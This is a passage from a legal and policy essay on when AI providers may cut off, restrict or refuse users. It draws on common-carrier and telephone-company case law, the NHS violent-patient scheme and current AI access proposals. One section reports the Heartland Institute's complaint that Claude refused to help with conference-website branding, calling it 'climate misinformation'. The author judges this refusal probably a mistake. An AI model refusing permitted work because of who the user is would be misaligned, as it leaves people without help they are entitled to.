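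### Hearing and duration when the aim is safety

Cutting off Doe's ex-boyfriend easily passes the test of aim, because the reason was her safety, which didn't depend on whether he deserved to lose ChatGPT. But a preventive measure can still last too long or give the person no chance to respond.

The duration of Kahn's order was reasonable because it ran to a fixed date, when Doe would have to justify a longer order. OpenAI's suspension was "pending a full review", with no end date for the review. Doe wanted a permanent ban, but if the man is dangerous because he is ill, treatment may reduce the danger, and the ban would then outlast the reason for it. A yearly review, like the one in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, would avoid this with little downside.

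The order was weaker on giving the user a chance to be heard. In an emergency, it is reasonable to lock an account before hearing from the user, but someone has to hear from him afterwards. A court could invite him to the next hearing. Because another court had found this man incompetent to stand trial, he might also need someone to speak for him. Any notice to him would have to protect Doe, who sued under a pseudonym partly because she feared that his threats would escalate.

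A hearing can also help the potential victim. In August 2025, OpenAI told the man which category of rule he had broken but, judging by the emails, did not ask him what he had been doing. He was eager to send OpenAI his report about Doe, so a reviewer who asked might have learned about her more than two months before she wrote to the company.

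## The duty to serve and its exceptions for abusive customers

Long before Jane Doe wanted a court to make a company turn a customer away, courts were hearing from customers who wanted a company to take them back. The law required inns, ferries, railways and telephone companies to serve the public, but some of their customers were drunk, violent or foul-mouthed. Judges therefore had to decide when these businesses could stop serving someone.

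### Where the duty came from

Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023) traces the duty to serve back to the Middle Ages, when English courts began to require certain businesses to accept all comers. These businesses included ferries, mills, inns and blacksmiths who shod horses. In *Jackson v. Rogers* (1683), a court held that a customer could sue a carrier for refusing to transport goods, just as a traveller could sue an innkeeper for refusing a room. American courts adopted the rule and later applied it to railways, telegraphs and telephones.

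The duty required a business to serve anyone who could pay, as long as it had room. Its prices also had to be reasonable, so that it couldn't keep out unwanted customers by charging more than they could afford. Jones (1906), in *A Treatise on the Law of Telegraph and Telephone Companies*, explains that a telegraph company couldn't escape the duty through its contracts, because it owed the duty to the public. A company that wilfully refused a proper message could owe exemplary damages, which exceed the customer's loss in order to punish the company. If it refused a message because it wrongly suspected an illegal purpose, it still had to pay ordinary damages.

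One justification for the duty to serve is that people need the service. Rockel (1889), in *The Law Relating to Telephones*, quotes Indiana's Supreme Court as calling the telephone an "indispensable instrument of commerce" about ten years after it was patented. Another is that customers may have no alternative, as when only one ferry serves a river crossing. Sitaraman mentions a theory that the duty began when labour shortages after the Black Death left people with few tradesmen to choose from. But a lack of alternatives can't explain every case, because many towns had more than one inn. Innkeepers may owe the duty because they invite the public in. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that an innkeeper who hangs out a sign implicitly promises to take in travellers.

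The justification for the duty to serve matters when a customer misbehaves. If people could freeze to death without a service, the case for supplying even bad customers is strong. Massachusetts, for example, forbids utilities to cut off home heating between mid-November and mid-March, even for customers who haven't paid. If the duty rests only on the business's invitation to customers, the business can presumably attach conditions, such as not hitting other guests. Monopolies fall in between, because their customers can't go elsewhere but may be able to manage without the service.

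### The case for reasonable exclusion

After social media companies banned Donald Trump in January 2021, some commentators proposed treating the companies as common carriers, which implied that they would have to take him back. Sitaraman replies that American law never gave common carriers an absolute duty to serve or an absolute right to exclude. They could turn people away for good reasons and through a fair process, a tradition Sitaraman calls "reasonable deplatforming". Whether an exclusion is reasonable depends on who excludes, what they exclude, when, why and how.

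An innkeeper normally decided alone whom to turn away, and a court reviewed the decision only if the traveller sued. In other cases, the government decides. A federal law requires a telephone company to disconnect a line, after giving the subscriber reasonable notice, if the police notify it that someone is using the line for illegal gambling. Sitaraman thinks at least some public control is essential, because a company may otherwise exclude people for its own benefit.

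A business can refuse to serve a person at all or refuse only some of what the person does. In *Hoover v. McChesney* (1897), the Postmaster General suspected an investment company of running an illegal lottery and stopped all mail to the company and its officers. A federal court in Kentucky held that the Post Office could refuse fraudulent letters but could not cut a person off from the mail entirely without due process. The Post Office had a legal monopoly, and people needed it for many purposes besides lotteries.

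Exclusion can also come before any new offence. In 1837, a New Hampshire court sided with an innkeeper who had barred a stagecoach driver with a record of fighting. The driver's past mattered because it helped to predict how he would behave at the inn, much as Kansas used past conduct as evidence of danger in *Hendricks*.

The reasons a company gives for refusing service may not be the real ones. In an 1880 case, railway staff made a Black woman leave the carriage reserved for ladies, claiming she was a well-known prostitute. The judge told the jury that a carrier must carry "good, bad, and indifferent" people if they behave properly on the journey. Sitaraman thinks the staff probably ejected her because of her race. The railway's lawyers had first tried to argue that she had to sit in a segregated car, although the railway had no such policy.

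Procedure matters most when a mistake would cause serious harm. In the 1970s, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility in Memphis had to give customers notice and a chance to object before cutting them off. That ruling was based on the constitutional duties of government bodies, so a private company's customers had to rely on ordinary law or a regulator for similar protection.

Sitaraman argues convincingly that a duty to serve is compatible with turning some people away. But the word "reasonable" can be used to justify discrimination. Southern states later required segregation on their railways, and many white people at the time would have called that reasonable. The tradition is therefore more useful for its particular decisions than as a general standard. The decisions closest to abuse of an AI model concern people who swore at telephone operators.

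### Telephone subscribers who swore

American Heritage's *1882 One Hundred Years Ago* (2024) dates the best-known dispute to December 1882. A. H. Pugh of Cincinnati, annoyed with the service, told the operator "you can shut up your damned old telephone" if he didn't get the person he wanted. The company took away his telephone, and he sued to get it back.

In *Pugh v. City and Suburban Telephone Association* (1883), an Ohio court sided with a telephone company that prohibited improper language. According to Rockel, the court worried that crossed wires might carry such remarks into somebody's family circle. It also held that all operators had a right to respect and protection from insult. One judge dissented, finding that the language was not improper in the circumstances.

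The Conservative's *Some Interesting Legal Decisions* (1902) summarises what appears to be the same case and adds that the subscriber had paid for a year in advance. In this version he often used the word "damn", whereas Rockel describes a single outburst. The difference matters because losing a prepaid telephone over one sentence would be very harsh. Neither account mentions a warning or a refund.

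A more careful decision came from an Iowa farming district, where Huffman shared a telephone line with several neighbours who could all hear one another's calls. When somebody whistled into the line while he was talking, he suggested the whistler might be a "chippy", an insulting word for a woman. Witnesses also accused him of bleating like a sheep at a neighbour he disliked, and his daughter of trilling into the mouthpiece. In late summer 1907, the manager warned him that he would lose his telephone if the disturbances continued. The company removed it that November.

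Ladd (1909), in *Huffman v. Marcy Mutual Telephone Co*, wrote for the Iowa Supreme Court that a telephone company may cut off a subscriber who keeps using improper language or disturbing others after a warning. The company doesn't need a written rule for this, because one person could otherwise ruin the line for everyone. But it should make "some allowance" for human weakness, and Ladd suggested that bad manners come more often from upbringing than from malice.

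The court approved an order to reconnect Huffman because the company had no evidence that he misbehaved in the two months after the warning. The company seems to have removed his telephone because another subscriber had threatened to give up theirs. The company's loss is better evidence for limits on exclusion, although Sitaraman reports the case as a victory for the company. A company with a duty to serve had to show that the abuse had continued, and a complaint from another customer wasn't enough.

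In January 1911, a Kentucky doctor named Bond and Starkey, the owner of his telephone service, swore at each other during a call. Starkey removed Bond's telephone, told him why and refunded the unused part of his fee. He later offered to reconnect Bond if he signed the usual contract, which banned profanity, but Bond refused. In *Bond v. Starkey*, Clarke held for Kentucky's highest court that a company may make its service conditional on a reasonable rule of this kind, and evidently gave no weight to Starkey's own swearing.

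The contract allowed Starkey to remove a telephone at once, without notice, which seems to conflict with *Huffman*. But Starkey had printed the rule against profanity in the directory, while the Iowa company had no published rules. The two decisions are compatible if a subscriber must know in advance, from a rule or a warning, what conduct could lead to losing their telephone.

Rockel also describes an 1885 Nebraska case that barred a telephone company from using its control of the service to win an unrelated dispute. A subscriber refused to pay for the months in which the company had failed to give him a directory, so the company removed his telephone and would not take him back. The court ordered the company to reinstall the telephone and told it to sue for the money if he owed any.

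The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 86873* (1977) describes the mildest measure, a temporary block on outgoing calls. At 3:15 one morning in January 1974, a man asked the operator to connect him to Leon Jaworski, the Watergate prosecutor, or to the head of the FBI. The man became abusive when the operator didn't connect him. After several warnings, the telephone company blocked his outgoing calls until 5:30. After another abusive call in March, it blocked them for about four and a half hours. He could still receive calls during both blocks.

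The commission found both interruptions justified because the company's published terms allowed them after a warning. It added that any compensation owed would have been a dollar or less. The interruptions were close to a soft withdrawal, because service came back within hours without the man having to do anything. But he also testified that he could not reach a doctor one day in May. The company's manager recalled that an operator had put his line on hold that day because of abusive language and restored it when he hung up. The commission did not address this incident in its formal findings, although it was potentially the most serious.

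Courts have also allowed lasting disconnections. In 1982, a federal appeals court upheld one against a Minnesota subscriber who kept making harassing and profane calls after a formal warning, even though the company had not given him a hearing.

All these operators were people, and the Ohio court relied partly on their right to respect. An AI provider could make that argument only if its model can be wronged, which is disputed. It could still use the argument about protecting other customers when one user's conduct affects them.

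### Passengers who were drunk, violent or rude

A badly behaved customer on a train or streetcar sits next to other passengers, so the danger is more obvious. Sitaraman relies here on a 1911 treatise by the legal scholar Bruce Wyman, which sorts the cases by whether the reason for refusing service was good or bad. A business with a duty to serve could not refuse people for being disagreeable or rude, or for slight misbehaviour. In 1835, an English court protected an exasperated traveller who had sworn at an innkeeper. But a Kentucky court approved of a railway ejecting a passenger who had pulled a knife.

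Carriers could usually exclude a passenger only while the problem lasted. They could refuse someone who was drunk or contagious, but generally had to accept the same person once they were sober or well. Habitual drunkards and suspected thieves were an exception, because their past gave the carrier reason to expect more trouble.

A carrier could also be held liable for tolerating an abusive passenger. In *Holton v. Boston Elevated Railway Co.* (1939), a drunk streetcar passenger pushed a woman, who broke her leg. Massachusetts' highest court held that a carrier must refuse a passenger who is belligerent and threatens the people around him. It left a jury to decide whether this man had behaved badly enough for the driver to notice.

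A carrier could therefore be sued for admitting someone dangerous or for refusing someone harmless, and an AI provider might be too if it follows Doe's advice about the wrong user. The courts judged carriers by what their staff could see or already knew at the time. A carrier could defend a refusal based on a passenger's threats, but not one based on a passenger's manners or reputation.

### Moving violent patients to another practice

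Withdrawing medical care can do more harm than cutting off a telephone, because the patient may become seriously ill. England's National Health Service (NHS) has to protect the staff of its general practices without leaving violent patients untreated. Its Special Allocation Scheme, originally called the Violent Patient Scheme, dates from 2004, according to NHS England. Patients who have been violent or aggressive at their practice get the same kind of care from another provider in a secure setting.

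A general practitioner (GP) practice can have a patient removed from its list immediately. Primary Care Support England (PCSE), which administers the lists, asks for a police incident number within seven days, according to its *Immediate removal* guidance. Under the same guidance, no patient should be without access to a GP, "even after a serious incident". If nobody told the police, or the practice reports the incident late, a local health official has to approve the removal, according to PCSE's *Immediate removal SAS process*. The provider that takes on the patient can also judge whether the removal was appropriate, which is a useful check because that provider has no stake in the dispute.

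PCSE then writes to the patient and should mark their record so that they can't register with another ordinary practice, according to *Removing violent patients and the special allocation scheme*, guidance from the BMA, the British doctors' union. The mark protects other practices but makes a wrong decision more damaging, because the patient can't leave the scheme by choosing another doctor, whereas a customer who quarrels with one shop can usually go to another.

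A panel keeps each case under review, and patients can appeal. NHS England's (2019) terms for appeal panels allow members to ask for more evidence, such as a risk assessment from the secure provider, and require them to consider the safety of staff and other patients. The appeal panel's decision is final. Essex LMCs' *LMC Document Zero Tolerance* (2021), a guide for local practices, points out that the national regulations have mentioned appeals since 2020 without setting out how one should work.

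Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily entitle a patient to return to their old practice. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that some removed patients were wrongly told they could go back to the practice that had removed them. One GP leader thought that a patient who had fallen out with a single member of staff might not belong on the scheme, but should still go to a different practice. A transfer can give the patient ordinary care without requiring the staff to see them again.

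The scheme can still do serious harm. A coroner investigated the death of a 33-year-old autistic man in Devon whose practice had removed him as a patient. According to Pulse's *GPs urged to take ‘additional considerations’ before placing patients on SAS scheme*, the coroner found that the scheme could not meet his health needs, and named the removal and transfer as possible factors in his decline. NHS England changed its guidance, and GPs must now consider learning disabilities and neurodivergence before removing a patient. The man had access to a doctor throughout, at least formally, so keeping a service available isn't enough if the replacement doesn't suit the person.

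More checks before removing a patient might prevent such cases, but they would leave staff exposed to violent patients for longer. Imperial College London's *Balancing Patient Safety and Human Rights* sensibly recommends acting at once when the risk is high, then justifying and reviewing the decision in detail afterwards. This is easier to accept when the patient has another doctor in the meantime. The NHS can arrange that because it pays for the whole system, but nobody can assign a customer removed by one company to its competitor.

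### The German stadium ban

In April 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a football fan's ban from stadiums. Fans had clashed after a match in Duisburg in 2006, and police took the names of a group that included the fan, a teenage Bayern Munich supporter. The home club banned him from stadiums throughout Germany for about two years. Prosecutors investigated him for breach of the peace but dropped the case as too minor to pursue.

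The court held that the constitutional guarantee of equality limits some private organisers, even though a football club isn't a common carrier and watching football isn't a necessity. If organisers open a large event to the public, and exclusion would shut someone out of a significant part of social life, they need an objective reason to exclude that person. They must make a reasonable effort to establish the facts, which in principle includes hearing from the person beforehand, and must give their reasons on request.

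The fan still lost, because the club didn't have to prove he had committed a crime. The ban was meant to prevent future violence, so a well-founded concern about that was enough. His presence in a group that had turned violent helped support that concern. This fairly low standard could lead to a ban for someone who was merely standing near violent people. A hearing is therefore particularly valuable, since it may be an innocent person's only chance to explain why they were there.

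The decision reaches much the same result as *Huffman* without any tradition of common carriage. Three years later, Germany's highest civil court used contract law to require Facebook to hear its users. The requirement that exclusion be fair can evidently rest on more than one legal theory.

### Whether common carriage is a coherent body of law

The variation among the theories fits the conclusion of *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024), which examines American communications law since the Civil War and finds no general law of common carriage. Regulators designed separate rules for telephones, broadcasting, cable television and internet access, each for a particular technology at a particular time.

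Reid argues that people who invoke common carriage conflate three issues: which businesses count as common carriers, what rules those businesses must follow, and whether the First Amendment allows the government to impose those rules. Settling one does not settle the others. For example, a legislature could call a company a common carrier without showing that it may force the company to carry speech the company objects to.

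Courts have drawn opposite conclusions from the common carriage tradition. When Texas and Florida restricted how social media companies moderate posts, a federal appeals judge used common carriage to defend the Texas law. Another appeals court held that such companies aren't common carriers because they exercise editorial judgment. Reid thinks the label distracts judges from the real disagreement, which is about how much power the government should have over these companies.

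The old telephone sources support Reid on classification. Ladd treated telephone companies as common carriers, while Jones thought such companies were common carriers only if a statute made them so. But Jones agreed that they must serve the public impartially, which suggests that some of the practical rules can survive even if the common-carrier category doesn't.

There is therefore a stronger case for learning from these rules than for imposing them by analogy. Judges, regulators and health officials have repeatedly had to protect staff and other customers from someone who still needed the service. Under different laws, several of them settled on fair notice, evidence of a continuing problem and a way to regain service. A company can copy these solutions because they work, however a court would classify the company. But they do not prove that any new kind of business has a duty to serve,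 and decisions such as *Pugh* show that the old protections were sometimes weak.

### What the history adds to the six questions

A duty to serve makes the most difference to what a customer is entitled to by default. Pugh was entitled to a telephone as long as he followed reasonable rules, so the company couldn't defend itself by arguing that he was no worse off than a stranger. It had to show that he had broken a reasonable rule. Without such a duty, a customer who wants service restored needs another legal basis for the claim.

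*Huffman* offers a way to test whether a withdrawal of service is protective without knowing the company's motive, which is to ask whether it could still protect anyone. Removing the telephone during the disturbances would have protected the neighbours, but removing it two months after the disturbances had stopped protected nobody. The company's motive was probably to keep a customer. The neighbour who demanded the removal may well have wanted a punishment, and a provider that bans someone to satisfy an angry public could likewise end up carrying out a punishment that others want.

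The California company had a narrow measure available in 1974, even though its equipment was far cruder than an AI provider's. Blocking outgoing calls stopped the abuse of the operators without affecting the rest of the service. The NHS scheme is narrow in a different way, because the patient loses access to one practice but keeps the right to treatment.

Starkey's offer to reconnect the doctor is a good model for deciding how long a withdrawal of service should last. He asked Bond to accept a rule about future calls and did not demand an apology for the earlier one. He also told Bond that he had removed the telephone "for no other reason than the profane language you used today". This was a good message because Bond could dispute the reason or change his behaviour, and a customer can do neither with a notice that names only a category of offence.

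Starkey also returned the unused fee, which Anthropic's European terms do not promise to a subscriber who loses access for a material breach. Financial loss is the easiest side effect of a cutoff to avoid, but a refund doesn't make up for being unable to reach a doctor by phone or get proper treatment at a new clinic. The more people depend on a service, the more a company needs to find out what else they use it for before cutting them off, and the stronger the case for leaving emergency uses open.

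## Whether AI providers should have a duty to serve

A. H. Pugh could sue to get his telephone back because the company that removed it had a duty to serve the public. A user who loses a ChatGPT or Claude account generally has no such claim, but some people think AI companies should have a similar duty. OpenAI's head of policy, Lehane, came close to agreeing in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), which proposed treating access to AI as a right. OpenAI would presumably gain customers if governments took up the idea.

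The argument for a duty to serve goes roughly like this:

1. People increasingly need AI for ordinary life and work.
2. A few companies supply the best models.
3. A company that can refuse people something they need has power over them.
4. The law has limited this kind of power before, by imposing a duty to serve.
5. The law should therefore do the same with AI providers.

A moderate need for AI would support only a moderate duty, so it matters how far each step is true.

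### How much people need AI

Businesses that sell AI products have the clearest need. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up programme, had built themselves around AI from the start. Nearly all of them depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If such a company loses access to its model, it has little to sell until it connects another.

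It is harder to say how much individuals need AI. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord's lawyer, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI against her, while she has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Frazier also cites a study by Julian Nyarko of Stanford, in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' 75% of the time. Maria could therefore lose a lot without a good model when the eviction notice arrives.

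However, Maria can still answer the notice and run her restaurant without AI. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) suggest a more demanding test in *Access to Generative AI*. They write that access to a new technology often starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people who lack it can't participate meaningfully in society. AI would clearly pass this test if, for example, a benefits office accepted applications only through an AI assistant. Most of Frazier's evidence shows instead that people with AI are getting ahead of people without it.

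A large enough disadvantage can still shut people out of their work. If other bookkeepers finish a job in an hour with AI, one who takes all day without it may soon have no clients. Programmers may already need AI to compete, but many other people could manage without their favourite chatbot.

### How few companies supply the best models

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on API access to AI models in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. The first three companies together received 88%.

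The providers' ranking changes quickly; OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that AI could become a "serial monopoly", in which companies dominate in turn and each does lasting damage while it leads. That is a real worry for a start-up competing with the current leader, but it matters less to someone who needs a broken program fixed, since any of the three could fix it.

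Users can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model at home has no account for the developer to close. But the most capable ones need expensive hardware, as log4j found. Solaiman (2025) notes more generally, in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, that people may be free to use a model but lack the computing power, interface or skills to do so. Renting access from a company that hosts the model solves much of this problem. Several companies can host the same model, so a user banned by one can still get access through another.

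In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) doubt that open models will fix the industry's lack of competition. Open models run on chips and cloud computers that a few large companies control, and those companies can favour their own models. This is a good argument against relying on open models to break up an oligopoly, but a banned user needs only one adequate model from one willing host. A ban by one provider therefore seldom leaves a person without any AI, though they may lose access to the best models.

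### What an excluded user loses

A company can have power over its customers even when it has competitors. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) calls a business a functional monopoly if some of its users are effectively stuck with it, for instance because switching would cost too much.

Suppose an assistant is worth $50 a month to a user, and the next best one is worth $45. Moving costs the user $200, mostly in time spent recreating projects and instructions. A ban costs them $260 in the first year, but only $60 comes from using a worse assistant. If the provider gave them a month's notice and let them export everything, the cost of moving might fall to $50 and the total to $110. Rules requiring notice and data export would therefore give this user most of what they would get from a right to keep the account.

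Those rules would help much less if a user's work requires the best model, and a duty to serve would matter most to users like this. If the next best model were worth only $10 a month to them, they would lose $480 a year even if they switched smoothly.

Windsurf sells an AI coding tool that used Claude by default. In 2025, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic gave the company less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. This was about a month after the press reported that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors.

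Windsurf had not abused or misused Claude. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Windsurf later offered Claude again. Windsurf stayed in business, which suggests that a company can survive this kind of cut-off. But it was a large customer with other models to offer, and a smaller company might have closed.

### Whether AI providers resemble common carriers

Even if AI providers have this kind of power, the old law may not cover them. Sitaraman describes public utility law as covering businesses that resemble each other, with no checklist for which ones qualify. These businesses tend to sell services that people use as a means to other ends, in markets where competition works badly. AI is a plausible candidate by this standard.

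In *Off the Rails*, Ray thinks the historical law was much narrower. Until the 1860s, it imposed special duties on businesses that offered to carry people or goods for the general public or to lodge travellers, and on businesses that had accepted a special privilege from the government, such as a legal monopoly, public funding or the power to take private land. Ray rejects market power as a test and concludes that social networks are not common carriers.

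AI providers would probably fail Ray's tests too. They offer their services to the public, but they don't carry passengers or parcels, and they need no special privilege to sell access to a chatbot. Someone could argue that their data centres depend on public favours such as tax breaks, but a tax break is a much smaller privilege than a telephone monopoly.

Ray points out that people can sue a common carrier for refusing to serve them even without a statute. If a court classified OpenAI as a common carrier, every banned user in the court's jurisdiction might have a claim, without any rules about warnings, evidence or exceptions for danger. A legislature could write those rules first, which is a good reason to leave the decision to legislatures.

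### What the proposals would give a banned user

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and the applications that people use. They suggest that companies in the first three layers could be required to serve all comers on equal terms, with limited exceptions. The rules would cover prices as well as access, as the old duty to serve did. They also suggest separating cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a cloud company has no AI products of its own to favour. Regulators would find this easier to enforce, because checking what a company owns is simpler than checking whether it treats every customer fairly.

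This would help companies like Windsurf, but it might not help the debugging user, who types into a finished application. Narechania and Sitaraman do not list applications among the places for equal-access rules.

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a law for the model layer that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers and require providers to publish their policies on denying service. An abusive customer could hardly claim to be similarly situated to a polite one, so the draft seems to let providers withdraw service over abuse. It would not require them to serve companies that are under sanctions or controlled by foreign adversaries.

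The draft's exception for misuse needs rewriting. Under the draft, nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Ramzanali and Rajan evidently mean that providers *may* protect against these things, but the text only excuses them from having to, so a banned scammer could argue that the provider still had a duty to serve them. The draft also sets no minimum size for providers, so it would cover a start-up with ten customers.

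Frazier instead proposes a publicly funded "Token Floor", a monthly allowance of AI use that every American could spend with any certified provider. Congress could pay for it with a charge on the largest AI companies or with money from an existing fund for telephone and internet access. Price probably keeps far more people away from good AI than bans do, and equal prices don't help someone who can't afford them.

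The allowance would not oblige any provider to accept a particular person. Because it would not be tied to a single company, a user banned by one provider could use it with another. Congress could go further and certify only providers that agreed to fair rules on exclusion. Public money might also strengthen the historical case for a duty to serve, since Ray counts public funding among the privileges that created one. But supermarkets are not generally considered common carriers, even though the government helps people buy groceries.

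Governments have done little so far about AI providers denying service. No bill in Congress seems to give users a right to keep or regain an AI account. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, that would license AI companies, separate them from Big Tech platforms and put union and public-interest representatives on their boards. A licence would be a convenient place to add a duty to serve. The European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat other businesses, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

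### Accepting a customer without obeying every request

A telephone company connects nearly any call its customers make, so accepting a customer is almost the same as agreeing to do what they ask. The two are very different for an AI model, which can refuse one of a user's requests and help with the next.

A duty to accept customers would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because Anthropic was willing to have the Pentagon as a customer. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Only a duty to perform every lawful request would have given the Pentagon what it wanted.

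The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin cancelled the designation, holding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2026). The ruling restricts how the government may treat a critic, but does not establish that a provider can always refuse lawful work. Axios expected an appeal. Anthropic was also fighting a second designation in another court, which had declined to pause it in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

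A duty to fulfill every lawful request would go too far. Much harmful material is legal, such as a cruel but non-threatening letter to a grieving parent, and a model should be able to decline to write it. But a duty only to open accounts would be easy to evade, because a provider could let the model refuse everything a person asked. Providers could instead have a duty of even-handedness, under which a model may refuse a request only if it would refuse other people who asked for the same thing for the same purpose.

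### The Heartland Institute's complaint

The Heartland Institute, an American think tank known for disputing the scientific consensus on climate change, says that Claude refused it because of its views. Donald Kendal, who works there, described the incident in a 2026 article for Blaze Media. A colleague was using Claude to build a website for the institute's climate conferences and asked for ideas to make the Heartland branding more prominent. Claude declined, saying this would help in "making climate misinformation more polished and persuasive". Claude offered to help if the site had a different purpose or it had misread the situation.

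All of this comes from the complainant. Kendal quotes Claude's reply at length but does not include the earlier conversation, identify the version of Claude, or say whether the colleague took up the offer to clarify. The article has no response from Anthropic. Models can answer the same question differently on different days, so one refusal doesn't establish that Anthropic has a policy against Heartland.

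If Kendal's account is accurate, Claude refused one request from Heartland, and Anthropic did not ban it. The refusal may still have broken the duty of even-handedness. Anthropic could check by giving Claude the same request from an unknown blogger with an equally misleading website. If Claude helped the blogger, the refusal was about Heartland rather than the site's content; if it refused again, the content was the reason.

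Withdrawing service over abuse easily passes this kind of check, because anyone who sent the same forty insults could get the same response, whatever they believed. An abusive user can also get help again by stopping the insults. Heartland would have to change its views or hide its name, and a rule that people can satisfy by hiding their name mostly penalises those who are honest about who they are.

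Identity is sometimes relevant, as it was for the New Hampshire stagecoach driver known for fighting. Heartland's record similarly helps predict what its website will contain. But more prominent branding would add little to any harm the site did, since the same articles would appear either way. On the available evidence, the refusal therefore looks like a mistake.

Kendal compares the refusal to a power company cutting off a newspaper over its editorials. The comparison would be fair if Anthropic had closed Heartland's account. It fits this refusal less well, because a power company doesn't help design the newspaper. Kendal also accepts that AI should not help with fraud or violence, so the duty he wants has exceptions.

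### Whether a model's output is its provider's speech

American providers could object that a duty to serve would force them to speak. They would probably cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 U.S. Supreme Court decision on Florida and Texas social media laws. The majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a business that curates other people's speech from having to include messages it would rather leave out.

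As Ray explains, though, the Court did not finally decide whether either law was valid. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the challenges to the laws as a whole. The majority did not mention common carriers. Justice Alito thought the common-carrier argument "deserves serious treatment", and Justice Thomas urged the lower courts to consider it. The decision also concerned companies that arrange other people's posts, so how it applies to a model that composes its own replies is open to dispute.

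An AI provider's free-speech objection to a duty to serve is stronger than a social network's in that the provider's training influences every word the model writes, but weaker in that the user asks for the words, usually nobody else sees them, and few people would take a corrected line of code for OpenAI's opinion. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, warns that regulation of expressive AI systems raises serious First Amendment problems when it forces companies to disclose information or interferes with their editorial judgment in designing AI. Even a rule requiring providers to publish their exclusion policies might face this objection.

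A duty that covers only accounts avoids most of the difficulty, because OpenAI could still decide what its models write even if a court made it reopen log4j's account. A duty to be even-handed raises more of the difficulty, because it would sometimes require the model to produce something the provider dislikes.

In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a website designer who did not want to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The majority held that the Constitution prevails when it conflicts with a law requiring businesses to serve the public. Many conservatives welcomed the decision, but Anthropic could use it to defend Claude's right not to design for Heartland, which would make the Heartland dispute a hard case. Ray notes that courts have not settled whether common carriers enjoy the same protection, so whether Anthropic is classified as one could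 decide such a case.

### Liability, abuse and competition

Providers also worry that a duty to serve would make them keep dangerous customers and then pay for the harm those customers do. *Doe v. OpenAI* shows the worry is realistic. A law could protect providers, as courts protected the old carriers, both when they exclude someone on good evidence of danger and when they keep serving someone because they have no such evidence.

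The law would still have to decide who pays for honest mistakes. Telegraph companies had to pay for theirs. Suppose a wrongful ban costs a user $500, about what log4j reported losing, and a human review costs the provider $5. If the provider had to compensate users and its reviewers caught every mistake, reviewing flagged accounts before banning them would save it money whenever more than one in 100 was innocent. At present, the user bears most of the loss, so the provider has less reason to pay for reviews.

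Another objection is that a duty to serve could force a model to endure abuse, but the duty could allow exceptions. The old telephone companies had a duty to serve, yet they could disconnect people who kept swearing at operators. A regulator who was sure that models feel nothing might call the comparison absurd and forbid providers to withdraw service over insults alone. But closing a chat inconveniences the user so little that even a modest reason, such as the possibility that the model minds the abuse, is enough. That possibility would be a weak defence for banning a customer who was entitled to service.

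The objection that competition already protects users is more persuasive. A user whom Anthropic bans can go to OpenAI or Google, and providers have an incentive to keep paying customers. Complying with regulation also costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily than new competitors can.

Competition protects wrongly banned users best when providers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three providers wrongly bans one user in 1,000. A person with accounts at all three has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all if the mistakes are unrelated, but the chance could be close to one in 1,000 if all three detectors wrongly flag the same kind of text. Security researchers are at particular risk because every provider has reason to watch for hacking. Researchers have already complained about restrictions at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

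Competition therefore protects the debugging user fairly well, but it protects people whose work looks suspicious or whose causes are unpopular less well. This supports a rule about how providers exclude people more than it supports a general duty to serve everyone.

### What a reasonable-exclusion rule would allow

Under such a rule, a large provider would have to accept anyone who paid and followed its published rules. It could withdraw service because of a person's conduct, or good evidence about what they were likely to do, but not because of their opinions or business ties to a rival. The table applies the rule to the withdrawals described so far.

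| Withdrawal | Allowed? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing over insults | Yes | The user can resume without apologising |
| Refusing one request | Yes | The model would refuse others who asked for the same thing for the same purpose |
| Ending a chat | Yes | The user gets a warning and can open a new chat, and the model stays with people in immediate danger |
| Stricter filters or a message cap | Yes | The limit matches the violation and ends when the violations stop |
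| Suspension | Yes | The user gets a warning unless the danger is urgent, a specific reason, a chance to reply and an end or review date |
| Permanent ban | Rarely | A person has reviewed strong evidence of a lasting danger, and the user can reapply |
| Secretly worse answers | No | |
| Cutting off a customer that a rival may buy | No | |
| Locking a user's email over a coding tool | No, normally | The user also used the email account for the misuse |

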